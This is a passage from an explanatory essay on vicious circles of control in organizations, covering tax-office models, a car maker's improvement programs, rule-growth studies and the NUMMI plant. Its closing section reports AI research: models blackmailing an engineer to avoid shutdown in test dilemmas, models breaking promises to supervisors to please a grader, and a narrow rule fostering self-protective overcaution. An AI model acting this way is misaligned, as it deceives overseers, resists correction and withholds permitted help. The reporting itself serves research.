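When c is larger than d, the office loses a net c − d forms a day for each extra hour of supervision. The manager responds to each lost form with b more hours, so one extra hour this month causes b(c − d) extra hours next month. This is the loop gain, the amount of extra control that one unit of control causes after one trip round the loop.

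| | c − d = 0.8 | c − d = 2.4 | c − d = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop gain | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Supervision in month 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Month 2 | 14 | 22 | 6 |
| Month 3 | 15.6 | 36.4 | 7.6 |
| Month 4 | 16.2 | 53.7 | 7.0 |
| Level at which it settles | 16.7 | None | 7.1 |
| Performance at that level | 66.7 | None | 85.7 |

With a gain of 0.4, supervision rises by 4 hours, then 1.6, then 0.64, and soon stops growing. But the clerks still process about 13 fewer forms a day than they did when nobody supervised them, and the manager spends almost 17 hours a week on the supervision that slows them down. Because nothing is getting worse, people may feel no urgency to fix it.

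With a gain of 1.2, every round adds more than the last. In month 3, supervision reaches 36.4 hours, which would push performance below zero. That is impossible, because clerks can't process a negative number of forms. If performance stops at zero, the manager's formula gives at most 50 hours of supervision, so even this escalation has a ceiling. Someone would presumably have stepped in long before the office reached it.

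When supervision does more good than harm, the gain is negative and the loop is balancing. Performance improves to 85.7 but never reaches 100, because the manager supervises less as the shortfall shrinks. A manager can also overreact to a control that works. If c − d were −2.4, ten hours of supervision would lift performance to 104, and the manager would stop supervising. Performance would then fall back to 80, and the manager would resume the ten hours. The office would alternate between strict and lenient months indefinitely.

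The gain depends on the manager as much as on the clerks. Suppose the manager of the escalating office reacts half as strongly, so that b is 0.25. The gain drops to 0.6, and supervision settles at 12.5 hours with 50 forms a day, even though the clerks resent each hour as much as before. If the manager lowered the target to 90 instead, supervision would start at 5 hours rather than 10, but it would still grow by a larger amount each month.

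### Why loops seldom run away

The model unrealistically keeps c constant. Once all the clerks are doing the minimum, more supervision can't reduce their goodwill any further, so a loop's gain can start above 1 and end below it. An outsider would see a burst of new controls followed by years of stalemate.

This is one way to read Crozier's claim that failures strengthen the circle only within a certain margin. Beyond that margin he expected a crisis, which in the model would change the numbers themselves, for instance by bringing in a manager who reacts differently.

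Crozier also thought an organization's surroundings affect how rigid it can become. If it faces very little uncertainty, it can prescribe everything in advance and survive, as the tobacco monopoly did. If it faces extreme uncertainty, trying to adapt brings too little reward, and people again fall back on fixed procedures. Between these extremes, mistakes have consequences and people can do something about them. On this view, more competition would make a protected monopoly less rigid but might make a firm in a chaotic market more rigid.

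March and Simon's three diagrams leave out all these limits. In each, superiors who want more control choose a method that suits a machine, such as strict rules or delegation. The method has the effect they intended, but also an unintended one that increases the demand for control. In the small model, d stands for the intended effect and c for the unintended one.

In Gouldner's diagram, success weakens the reason for adding more rules, but in Selznick's, delegation grows after both success and failure, so nothing in the diagram reduces it. Of the three loops, Selznick's should therefore escalate most easily. In practice, an agency would eventually run out of money for new departments, or of tasks to give them.

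The organization theorist Michael Masuch examined such loops more generally in a 1985 article, *Vicious Circles in Organizations*. *Dynamic stability*, a study of a Scottish design firm, quotes his argument that people create the outcomes they are trying to avoid, and reproduce them by carrying on as before. An outcome can recur without growing, so Masuch's description also fits a loop that has settled. He added that complexity, meaning the number of possible causal links in a situation, "enhances the birth rate as well as the life expectancy of vicious circles". When there are many possible causes, people have trouble finding the one that matters.

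The design firm had about 40 staff and wanted both a steady income and creative breakthroughs. One of the researchers worked there from 2005 to 2008, partly as an account manager. Earlier writers had mostly described such vicious cycles as pulling a firm toward one aim at the expense of the other, and eventually into decline. At this firm, both aims survived and the cycle became stable. Staff and managers fell back on familiar habits, made half-hearted compromises and divided into "them and us", and some of the managers' actions helped sustain the cycle. This is only one firm, and its trouble concerned strategy more than supervision, but it shows that a vicious cycle can persist without escalating.

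### Two programs at a car maker

A manager who tightens control and sees worse results the next month has a chance to learn from them. But Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, described a loop in which results improve first. They studied an American car maker's division that designed and made electronic components. They drew on 64 interviews with 56 people, from executives to machine operators, about two improvement programs led by the same executive.

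One program aimed to shorten the time products spent in the factories. The executive had found that one product took 18 days to pass through a plant, and that for 99.5 percent of this time nobody was adding anything useful to it. It mostly sat in piles between machines. Supervisors wanted the piles because they kept a breakdown at one machine from idling the next. Between 1988 and 1995, the average time fell from about 15 days to less than one. This freed so much floor space that the division no longer needed two of its five planned factories, saving hundreds of millions of dollars.

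The other program was meant to raise the output of product development by 50 percent in two years. Engineers had to settle customers' requirements before starting a design, pass detailed reviews, and document new technologies on a "bookshelf" for colleagues to reuse. Beyond a point called the "wall of innovation", a design could include only proven technology.

The engineers on the pilot projects didn't have computers powerful enough for the new design software, and the bookshelf was nearly empty. To meet their deadlines, they abandoned much of the method. "We crashed through the wall of innovation and never looked back," one recalled. The executive rated the program a 50 percent success, but none of the engineers in the study thought it had materially changed their work.

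### The capability trap

People in both parts of the division had started with the same problem. When output falls short, they can work harder, repair the defective products, or remove the cause of the defects. A dull cutting tool, for example, keeps spoiling parts until somebody replaces it. Stopping the machine to do so lowers output at first but raises it later.

A supervisor who has to meet today's target keeps the machine running instead of stopping it for maintenance. Output holds up for a while, but worn tools accumulate and spoil more parts. The next shortfall leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Engineers fell into the same trap when they skipped documentation that would have saved time on later projects. One explained, "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch."

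The damage can begin long after people start to neglect improvement. Suppose a factory removes ten causes of defects a month while six new ones appear. If managers cut the time for this work so that the factory removes only eight, defects still decline and the cut looks harmless. If they then cut the time again so that it removes only five, the causes accumulate. By the time anyone notices the extra defects, the factory may also have new products and new staff, and people could blame either one instead.

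A person can fall into this trap with no manager involved. The trap becomes part of a vicious circle of control when a manager has to decide why output is low.

### Why pressure seems to work

Managers can see whether people are working much more easily than they can see a worn tool or a badly designed process. Psychologists have also found that people tend to explain others' behavior by character and overlook circumstances, a tendency called the fundamental attribution error. Repenning and Sterman thought the managers they studied were especially prone to this error because these managers were too busy to consider other explanations, did not expect ever to do the workers' jobs, and had superiors who judged them by results, not by how well they understood those results.

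A manager who thinks workers are lazy will put pressure on them. If they are already busy all day, they can produce more only by skipping maintenance, training and experiments. Output rises, and the manager, who can't see what they have skipped, concludes that they had effort to spare. When output falls months later, the manager assumes they have slacked off again.

The same thing could happen in a tax office. Its clerks process 80 forms a day and spend part of each week correcting the address list. Under pressure, they neglect the list and process 88. As letters go to wrong addresses and come back, the figure falls to 84, then 80, then 76. The head of the office saw pressure produce eight extra forms a day, and concludes that the gain faded because the pressure wore off. Repenning and Sterman call this mistake a self-confirming attribution error, because its consequences look like evidence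 for it.

When part of a project at the car maker was running late, the project manager's boss made him report by phone every hour until the prototype worked. The team soon solved the problem, which confirmed the boss's belief that he had been right to step in. But the team had already been working around the clock, and the calls took up some of its time.

Pressure stops working once people have given up all the time they had for improvement. According to Repenning and Sterman, managers who still blame the workers then turn to closer monitoring, and people who can't meet all of management's demands start to cheat. In the factories, managers judged supervisors daily on how much each worker produced, but also wanted smaller stocks of unfinished parts. Supervisors secretly built up stocks so that they could run 800 units on a day when the schedule called for 700. Engineers called their weekly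 review the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on time. Some managers responded by telling teams they had less time than they did, which led to more shortcuts and errors.

When managers discover such tricks, they have real evidence that their staff cannot be trusted. A manager who distrusts staff can thus make them untrustworthy, much as a town that expects builders to cheat can end up with more who do. The airport officers who hid from cameras were avoiding the surveillance itself, whereas the car maker's supervisors were trying to satisfy two demands at once. Management could have ended the supervisors' deception by dropping one of the demands.

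The interviews show that some managers blamed character. The head of the product development program attributed its difficulties to a "western type of engineer" who lacked the discipline of the Japanese and the Germans, and did not mention deadlines. A factory supervisor said the other program had succeeded because people gave up the theory that "someone is screwing up". The interviews are weaker evidence that pressure created these beliefs, since both men were explaining how things had turned out, and either could have held his view for years.

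### Why one program escaped

Repenning and Sterman attributed the different outcomes mainly to delay. Making a product never took more than a month, so the executive had to defend the factory program for only a few months before it showed results. Little else changed in that time, so the cause of the improvement was fairly clear. The early gains also gave people more time for improvement, so the same loop that had trapped them now produced further gains.

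Time that engineers spent on the new method reduced their output at once, but because development projects took more than three years, the benefits could not appear until much later. By then technology, staff and competitors would have changed, and nobody could have been sure what had caused any gains. Repenning and Sterman therefore expect the trap to be most common where improvement takes a long time to produce results, where much else is changing, and where people and machines have no spare capacity.

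Delay also makes it harder to find out whether pressure works by stopping it for a while. In the small model, supervision does all its harm within the month, so a manager who stopped it for a month would see its true effect. At the car maker, people without pressure would have gone back to maintenance and documentation, and output would have fallen at first. A manager who ended the trial after a month would have concluded that the pressure had been necessary.

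The explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested on these two cases because Repenning and Sterman developed it from them. They also chose the programs for their contrasting results, and the programs differed in more than delay. The engineers had unsuitable computers, and when new ones arrived, the software was incompatible with what the rest of the organization used. A proper test would compare many programs with long and short delays.

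### Do rules breed rules?

Rules are easier to track over decades than supervision, because organizations write them down and date them. In *Limits to bureaucratic growth*, Schulz (1998) used the records of a large American research university to test whether having more rules leads to more new ones. He found that the more rules the university had, the more slowly it produced new ones.

His explanation is that each rule makes some kind of problem routine. An office that already has instructions for widows, sons and foreign death certificates meets fewer cases that it doesn't know how to handle, so it has less reason to write another rule. This balancing loop counts against the more radical theories of bureaucratization, in which more rules lead to still more rules.

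The number of rules still rises when its growth slows, however, and the slowdown is not always a good sign. Schulz argued that an organization with many rules has fewer new experiences and so learns less, a danger Crozier would have recognized. An office that no longer hears about its errors will also write few new rules, so a count of rules can't distinguish it from an office whose rules work well.

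Schulz later wrote *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000) with Xueguang Zhou and James March, who co-wrote *Organizations*. The book studies Stanford University's written rules from 1891 to 1987. Vakkuri (2002) reports in *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, a Finnish review of the book, that Stanford created more rules than it abolished, but that the number of rules did not grow exponentially. Nor was it directly linked to the university's growth from 500 students to more than 12,000. New administrative rules tended to follow outside pressures such as cuts in public funding and new government regulation.

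Vakkuri also reports that the more often Stanford had changed a rule, the more likely it was to change that rule again. Such changes matter because they can add a great deal of control without adding a rule. If head office adds forty paragraphs to its instruction on signatures, a researcher who counts instructions will miss the increase.

*Weber and legal rule evolution* (2005) examined the number of sections and the length of the text in a regional water law over 90 years. Both declined overall. The law expanded gradually, mostly because legislators revised existing sections, and then shrank rapidly before expanding again. Court rulings, changes in political parties and shocks such as war drove the expansion. This pattern resembles Crozier's long routines and short crises, but he expected a crisis to bring more centralization, whereas this law became smaller and tighter.

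Dutch studies found much more growth. Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn (2012), in *European and national rules as potential red tape drivers*, counted the rules in Dutch competition law from 1962 to 2010 and found that every category had increased drastically. European rules replaced Dutch formal laws to a small extent, but they tended to come with more Dutch secondary rules, the detailed regulations issued under a law.

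In *Do rules breed rules?* (2018), Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn traced the process at Gasunie, a heavily regulated gas transport company. The number of rules had grown at the European, national and company levels, and interviews suggested that policymakers at different levels shared the responsibility. Rules breed rules here in the sense that a company writes procedures to comply with national regulations, which may themselves implement European ones. This cascade runs downward, and it would become a loop only if trouble with the company's procedures led a ministry or the European Union to regulate again.

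The growth of rules can depend on both the existing rules and who is in office. *Changing national rules* (2008) examined changes to Dutch higher-education rules from 1960 to 2004 and compared several possible influences, including the number of existing rules, the age and tenure of ministers, and the power of cabinets. Features of the body of rules, such as its size, were the most robust predictors, ahead of the characteristics of ministers and cabinets. So existing rules do affect later rulemaking, but this statistical link does not show that failures caused by one rule led to another.

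To show that, a researcher has to trace individual rules. Ricard (2022), in *Unveiling the Rules of the Game in a Pluralistic Organization*, was surprised that nobody had studied how a single rule leads to others. She had been a manager at a Canadian university, where a policy meant to reduce spending created unforeseen costs. For her thesis, she traced one rule at the Université du Québec à Montréal from the university's first decade until 2019. She also studied the unwritten expectations that departments develop in their daily work, which a count of documents would miss.

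### Arrows without numbers

In the small model, the office with a gain of 0.4 and the office with a gain of 1.2 have the same diagram, in which supervision lowers performance and lower performance leads to more supervision. The arrows cannot show that the first office will settle and the second will escalate.

Researchers in system dynamics, who build computer models of feedback, have long warned that one often can't tell from a diagram alone whether a loop is reinforcing or balancing, and that people find it hard to predict how even a few connected loops will behave (Sastry 1998, *Archetypal self-reinforcing structures in organizations*). The remedy is to build a model and test it. Drawing the diagram is still useful, because difficulty in drawing it may mean that the theory lacks a link. March and Simon had found a missing link of this kind in Merton's essay.

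To estimate the gain of a real loop, a researcher needs to measure, in the same workplace, how much supervision changes performance and how much managers change supervision when performance changes. The gain is the product of the two, so the loop stays weak if either is near zero. In Bernstein's phone factory, the second was close to zero because managers did not know that their watching lowered performance.

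Other studies measure only one of the two numbers. The Virginia Tech experiment measured how supervisors respond, and the meta-analyses of electronic monitoring measured how performance changes. Neither found much of an effect, which suggests that strong loops are uncommon. But multiplying a figure from a student laboratory by one from a factory would not give the gain of any real loop.

A better study would follow both numbers in one organization over several rounds. To separate cause from effect, it would need changes in supervision unrelated to performance, such as a supervisor's illness or a hiring freeze. The gain could also change during the study. It might fall from 1.2 at the start of a crackdown to 0.3 a year later, with the same manager and clerks, because the clerks had no goodwill left to lose.

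## Rules that do not set off the circle

Having many rules is not enough to start a vicious circle. At a car factory in Fremont, California, written instructions covered almost every movement on the assembly line, yet workers were seldom absent, filed few grievances and made thousands of suggestions a year.

Paul Adler studied the factory in the late 1980s, and that research shaped the distinction he and Bryan Borys later drew between rules that coerce people and rules that help them. Adler and Borys thought researchers had concentrated on how many rules an organization has and neglected what kind they are.

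### Surveys that disagree

Surveys of formalization, the extent of an organization's written rules, procedures and instructions, have produced conflicting results. In an electronics firm and a radio station, more formalization was associated with more absence, more stress and less job satisfaction. But forest rangers and physicians were more satisfied where procedures were more formal. A study of technical professionals suggested one reason for the higher satisfaction. Rules exposed the professionals to more conflicting demands but also clarified their duties, and the added clarity outweighed the conflict.

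Some researchers explained the disagreement by the type of work, arguing that rules suit routine tasks and frustrate people whose tasks vary. Adler and Borys considered this incomplete, because it implies that people with dull jobs can at best put up with rules. They cited a study of police staff in which the amount of formalization was only weakly related to emotional exhaustion. How flexibly managers interpreted the rules predicted it much better.

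Adler and Borys called formalization coercive when its purpose is to extract effort and compliance from people whom managers do not trust, and enabling when it is meant to help committed people do their work well. The idea came from research on equipment. By the 1970s, Xerox photocopiers had become so complicated that people walked away from paper jams. The company gave up trying to build a foolproof machine and redesigned its copiers so that users could see what had gone wrong and fix it. Jams then mattered less, even if they happened just as often.

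### One instruction written two ways

The tax office could write its instruction on missing signatures in either style. Under the coercive version, clerks must return every unsigned form, apart from listed exceptions, and get a supervisor's approval for anything else. Each clerk signs a copy of the instruction so that head office can identify who is to blame if something goes wrong.

The enabling version can be just as long. The table shows how it would include the four features Adler and Borys identified. They did not match these features to the links of a vicious circle, but each feature would weaken a different link.

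| Feature | In the enabling instruction | Link it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Repair: users can correct the procedure | Clerks record the cases it doesn't fit and revise it every month | A rule fails, and head office adds another |
| Internal transparency: users can see its reasons | It explains that the signature stops refunds from going to the wrong person | Clerks come to treat the rule as an end in itself |
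| Global transparency: users can see the wider process | It describes the checks other units make, and clerks can look up where any claim is | Units drift toward their own aims, or gain power from what only they know |
| Flexibility: users can depart from the procedure | A clerk may accept other proof of identity and note what it was | Rigid treatment angers clients, or staff break the rule secretly and arouse suspicion |

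None of these features deals with minimum acceptable behavior. A clerk who doesn't care where the money goes could accept any piece of paper as proof and finish early. Adler and Borys conceded that enabling rules are unavailable where employees' goals diverge from the organization's.

They had seen both styles in use. At one organization with a new international quality certificate, engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them like contracts. Management wanted a record in case of quality problems, but workers thought their superiors were protecting themselves, and secretly worked around the procedures. At another, engineers in a hurry were skipping steps in the procedure for changing a product's design. A task force found that they could safely skip some of these steps. It wrote four versions of the procedure and explained when to use each, so the engineers could take shortcuts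 openly.

A procedure can also change from one type to the other. One company introduced a tracking system to let everyone see how design changes were progressing. Within months, some managers were using it to pressure their own engineers and disparage rival departments. A senior manager stepped in, fearing that people would start to manipulate it. Reading a rulebook is therefore not enough to tell whether its rules are coercive.

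This makes the distinction hard to test. The early surveys can't confirm it, because Adler and Borys devised it to explain those surveys, and they called for new tests. *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* cites later studies that applied the idea in schools and a restaurant chain. For a convincing test, researchers would have to classify the rules before asking employees how they feel. Otherwise, contented staff may describe any rules as helpful, and the type of rule will seem to explain contentment that came from good pay or a kind boss.

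### The Fremont plant before and after

General Motors (GM) ran the Fremont plant from 1963 until closing it in 1982. Lean Blog's *NPR Story on the End of the Line at NUMMI* (2010) describes workers drinking on the job and sabotaging cars, and managers looking for stand-ins at the bar across the street. Toyota and GM reopened the plant as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), which built its first car in December 1984. Toyota managed production. The same union represented the workers, and about 85 percent of those hired in the first 20 months had worked at the old plant.

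Adler (1992) reports in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* that the new plant regulated work far more closely than the old one had. Under GM, 82 industrial engineers had set the job standards. A union official recalled that the foreman would nod at the engineer's design and then change it to suit himself, and that the worker would do the same with the foreman's version. Nobody could correct a method when the written version bore so little relation to how the work was done.

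NUMMI had no such engineers. Workers timed one another with stopwatches, agreed on the best sequence of movements and wrote it down, and everyone on both shifts had to follow it. When a worker departed from the method, supervisors took this as a sign that either the worker needed training or the method needed revising. This is a balancing loop, because a failure can lead to a better rule instead of an additional one.

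| | Fremont under GM | NUMMI | Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labor per car | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability index | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Absence | 20–25% | About 3% | Not reported |

The hours and reliability scores come from John Krafcik's 1986 comparison of four plants, which MacDuffie and Pil (2012) describe as the beginning of a much larger international study. Krafcik had been a quality engineer at NUMMI, so he knew the plant well but was not judging it as an outsider. After he adjusted for differences in the cars and the technology, NUMMI needed 19.6 hours per car, compared with 30.8 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts.

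The results still held in 1991, when buyers reported 117 problems per 100 NUMMI cars in the first 90 days, compared with an industry average of 140. More than 85 percent of employees took part in the suggestion program, and over 90 percent said in an internal survey that they were satisfied.

The fall in absence is weaker evidence for enabling rules, because NUMMI also had a strict attendance rule that no longer distinguished between excused and unexcused absences. Workers got a written warning after three absences in 90 days, and those who kept missing shifts were warned again and then dismissed. The company had dismissed more than 80 people this way by the time of Adler's interviews. Absence probably fell both because some people liked the work more and because others were afraid of losing their jobs.

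NUMMI had more rules about how to do a job but fewer about who could do it. The union contract shrank from about 250 pages to 80, and more than 80 job classifications for production workers became one. In Crozier's tobacco factories, rules about who could do which job had kept the machine operators dependent on the mechanics.

Adler's evidence on what people thought comes from interviews with 16 people, including managers, union officials and workers. Management reviewed the first set of interviews before publication but asked for no changes. Adler also had the union's opposition group introduce him to critics of the plant, and even they preferred it to the old plant.

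### Can both sides gain influence?

Arnold Tannenbaum argued in *Control in Organizations* (1962) that the amount of control in an organization is not fixed, so one side can gain influence without the other losing it. When a supervisor and staff ignore each other, neither has much influence over the other. If they start to listen to one another, both gain influence. On this view, a manager who lets clerks revise their own instructions need not lose authority, even if the manager fears it.

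He drew on a study of 31 departments of one company, all doing much the same work. Employees rated how much influence the manager, the supervisors and the workers had on what went on in their department. In the most productive third, all three groups had more influence than in the least productive third. Workers at a new, highly automated power plant likewise rated their own influence higher than workers at an older plant did (3.12 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), and their foremen's influence higher too (3.51 compared with 2.42). They also found their foremen less bossy.

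These ratings record what employees believed, and success may make everyone in a department feel influential. An experiment with about 200 office clerks partly avoids this problem because the change in control came first. The clerks began to decide matters such as vacation schedules and work assignments. Their morale and productivity rose, and they did not think their superiors had lost a corresponding amount of control.

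But productivity also rose in a contrasting group whose clerks lost control, although their morale and loyalty fell. Tannenbaum doubted that this could last. A manager who looked only at first-year output would have had no reason to give the clerks more control. More influence also had drawbacks. The clerks who gained it felt less of a sense of accomplishment at the end of the day, and workers at the new power plant more often felt jumpy. In 30 car dealerships, the total amount of control had no relation to performance.

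NUMMI fits Tannenbaum's idea fairly well. Adler thought both sides had gained power on the shop floor, because managers could see at once how well people were working and workers could more easily disrupt production. Each worker could pull a cord that stopped the line if nobody solved the problem in time. Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997), in *Stability and Change at NUMMI*, report that Toyota's managers argued about whether to install the cord before deciding to do so. "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest," one of them recalled. One worker later complained that group leaders hurried over to restart the line without finding out what was wrong, though Adler thought this problem was temporary.

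### Hard work, safe jobs and few alternatives

Critics had less flattering explanations for NUMMI's results. Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter called its system "management by stress". In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, a reply to another article by Adler and a coauthor objected that the two seemed to think such factories could organize learning only through "revamped and intensified Taylorism".

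People at NUMMI worked harder. GM's standards had kept an experienced worker at Fremont busy for about 45 seconds of every minute, while NUMMI's norm was closer to 57. By a rough calculation, if production workers at Framingham had gone from the old Fremont pace to NUMMI's, the plant's adjusted figure of 30.8 hours per car would have fallen to about 25, roughly half of the way to NUMMI's 19.6. The faster pace could therefore explain much of the gain in productivity, but it is a poor explanation for more reliable cars.

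Enabling rules depend on people revealing faster methods, but one worker, Carlos Romero, refused to tell managers when he had seconds to spare because he expected them to give him more work. The operators in Bernstein's phone factory also kept what they knew to themselves.

Workers had even more reason to hold back a faster method if it might cost someone a job. NUMMI's contract dealt with this by requiring the company to cut managers' pay and take back contracted-out work before laying anyone off. In 1988, poor sales left the plant using less than 60 percent of its capacity, but it laid off nobody. Surplus workers went into training or joined teams looking for improvements. In return for this security, the union had accepted many changes in how the plant ran and given up GM's generous supplement for laid-off workers.

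Workers also had few alternatives. At the end of 1983, about 40 percent of those who had lost their jobs at Fremont were still unemployed, and those who had found work in other industries had taken pay cuts averaging about 40 percent. Romero said management used the fear of another closure to keep people in line. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, replied that plenty of plants had closed without such an improvement afterward. He said that if the old managers had returned with their old methods, the workers would have gone back to their old ways.

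Nano argues well that fear is not the whole explanation. But the argument doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the job guarantee and the new managers, because the methods, the guarantee and the managers all changed together. New workers also received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, according to Adler and colleagues, while a typical American car worker was lucky to get 40 in the first year.

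Other organizations had some of these conditions without the others. Production workers in Crozier's tobacco factories had complete job security and a strong union, but the vicious circle persisted there, so job security is not enough to prevent it. Adler and Borys thought the lack of competition had helped to keep it going. Mazda had promised workers at its plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, the same kind of trust and respect. According to an account that Adler cites, local managers abandoned the promise under pressure to raise production quickly, and the workers' union leaders lost office to a group of dissidents.

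The bargain and the type of rule probably serve different purposes. Job security and a fair pace give workers a reason to report that a method is failing, and the right to repair the method gives their reports some effect. Workers at the tobacco factories had no such right. An employer who copied NUMMI's use of stopwatches without its job guarantee would be asking workers to help eliminate their own jobs.

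Managers' and workers' interests did not fully converge even at NUMMI. Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997) recount in *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System* that the workplace safety agency OSHA cited the plant in 1993 for neglecting ergonomics, the fit between a job and the worker's body. The next model introduction they studied, two years later, went better. They concluded that managers may find it worthwhile to improve safety when they depend on workers' commitment and also face a strong employee voice and strong regulators. Outside control seems to have helped the plant correct itself.

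Workers also complained of favoritism. Under the old contract, seniority had decided most promotions and transfers, so managers had little room to favor anyone. NUMMI gave managers more discretion, and one worker who had failed to get a transfer off the line found that the job had gone to the superintendent's brother. In March 1988, the union and management agreed on a joint committee and a points formula for choosing team leaders. Resentment of a privilege had led to an impersonal rule, as Crozier would have expected, though this time both sides wrote the rule. In a 1991 survey, favoritism was still the workers' main concern.

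## Where AI oversight could set off a similar circle

AI oversight consists of the rules, training signals, monitoring and review by which people direct and check AI systems. A vicious circle could start even if the tax office replaced its clerks with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can read letters and write replies. The model might pay a refund to a stranger who copied a dead man's details from a newspaper. If the company that supplies the model then trained it to require the taxpayer's own signature, it would turn away the next widow claiming her husband's refund. Her complaint might lead the company to train the model to allow an exception, which could let another stranger through.

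The circle continues only if failures lead to more oversight and the added oversight causes further failures. The evidence for these two links is different for model training, model use, and the organizations that build and regulate models.

### A rule that could teach the wrong lesson

A model usually learns first to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic test.

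In this training, the AI company Anthropic uses a long written description of the character it wants for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) weighs rules against judgment in terms that Merton would have recognized. Rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they don't cover every situation, and following a rule rigidly leads to poor results where it no longer serves its goal.

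Askell and colleagues then argue that training Claude to follow a narrow rule could also change its behavior elsewhere. Suppose Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in the unusual cases where this does the person no good. Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to, and act accordingly on quite different subjects.

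March and Simon's official protected himself because angry clients threatened him, but in the constitution's version, following the rule could itself produce the self-protective habit. A loop would form if the developer responded to evasive answers about money or health by writing a narrow rule for each, and each new rule strengthened the habit.

Anthropic's remedy is to explain the rules it wants Claude to follow and to keep absolute prohibitions for a few matters. Askell and colleagues think firm rules make most sense where errors are very costly, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. If a specific guideline seems to require something unethical, they think Anthropic probably worded it badly or failed to foresee the case. Adler and Borys would have called this approach enabling, since Anthropic gives the reasons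 for its rules and expects them to need repair.

Experiments support the general premise that narrow training can have broad effects. Models trained on one kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, have then given harmful advice and behaved deceptively in unrelated tasks. But those models learned to do something harmful, whereas the constitution's example concerns too much caution.

A trait can also spread in training without anyone rewarding it. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depends only on an answer's quality, but good answers are more likely than bad ones to have some other trait. Suppose a model gives good answers half the time, and a self-protective warning appears in 60 percent of its good answers and 20 percent of its bad ones, or 40 percent of all answers. If training raises the share of good answers to 90 percent and changes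 nothing else, warnings will appear in 56 percent of answers. If warnings were more common in bad answers, the same training would make them rarer.

Anthropic has tested whether models follow rules better when they learn the reasons for them, using a method it calls model spec midtraining. Before a model learns from examples of good conduct, it trains on varied artificial documents that discuss its specification (the written account of how it should behave) and the reasons behind it. The hypothesis is that examples alone leave a model too many ways to generalize. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models generalized better from specifications that explained the values behind the rules than from lists of rules. The documents had to present the behavior as a direct consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

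This supports Anthropic's remedy more than its diagnosis. Models that learned only the rules tended to reinterpret their safety guidelines and so applied them too loosely, whereas the constitution warns of a model that protects itself by applying a rule too strictly. A closer test would train one copy of a model on a narrow rule and another on the same rule and an explanation of its purpose, then count how often each refused harmless requests on other subjects.

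Developers respond to failures by changing how they train their models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case study in which models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's leading models at the time were the first it had assessed for such problems during training, and it found this one among several. The company then changed its training. Such a response to failure is one of the two links a vicious circle needs, but a balancing loop would begin in the same way.

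Some results look more like a balancing loop. OpenAI reports that using reinforcement learning to strengthen a set of beneficial traits in its models also improved their conduct more broadly. This is direct evidence against the idea that correcting a model's conduct generally makes it worse elsewhere. Scores on these traits also rose substantially between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Thinking a year later, but that is weaker evidence because so much else about the models changed in that year.

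### Learning what the grader wants

A good score can mislead if the model has learned what graders like. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows their intentions behaves the same as one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then did a coding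 task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader.

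In the documents, the grader's preferences always conflict with somebody else's, so that a model's behavior shows whom it is trying to please. If a model learns only that graders like a certain style of code, it may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers had seen models make inferences of this kind in early trials.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, developers or European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during the run. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than just more suggestible.

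Højmark and colleagues argue that training against a failure may teach the model to satisfy the check without changing how it behaves elsewhere. If the developer responded to each remaining failure by adding another check, the result would be a vicious circle of control.

The o3 run did not contain that circle, because its graders were added to make the model more capable, not in response to misconduct. The results are good evidence that graded training can make a model more attentive to graders, but they do not show that safety checks have the same effect. The measurements cover only coding tasks, and the percentages do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, because these versions had no safety training.

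The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this type of training, and did not find it. This was a small study of a different model, done during a training course, so it can't overturn the o3 result. But it suggests that the outcome depends on the model or on the amount and kind of training.

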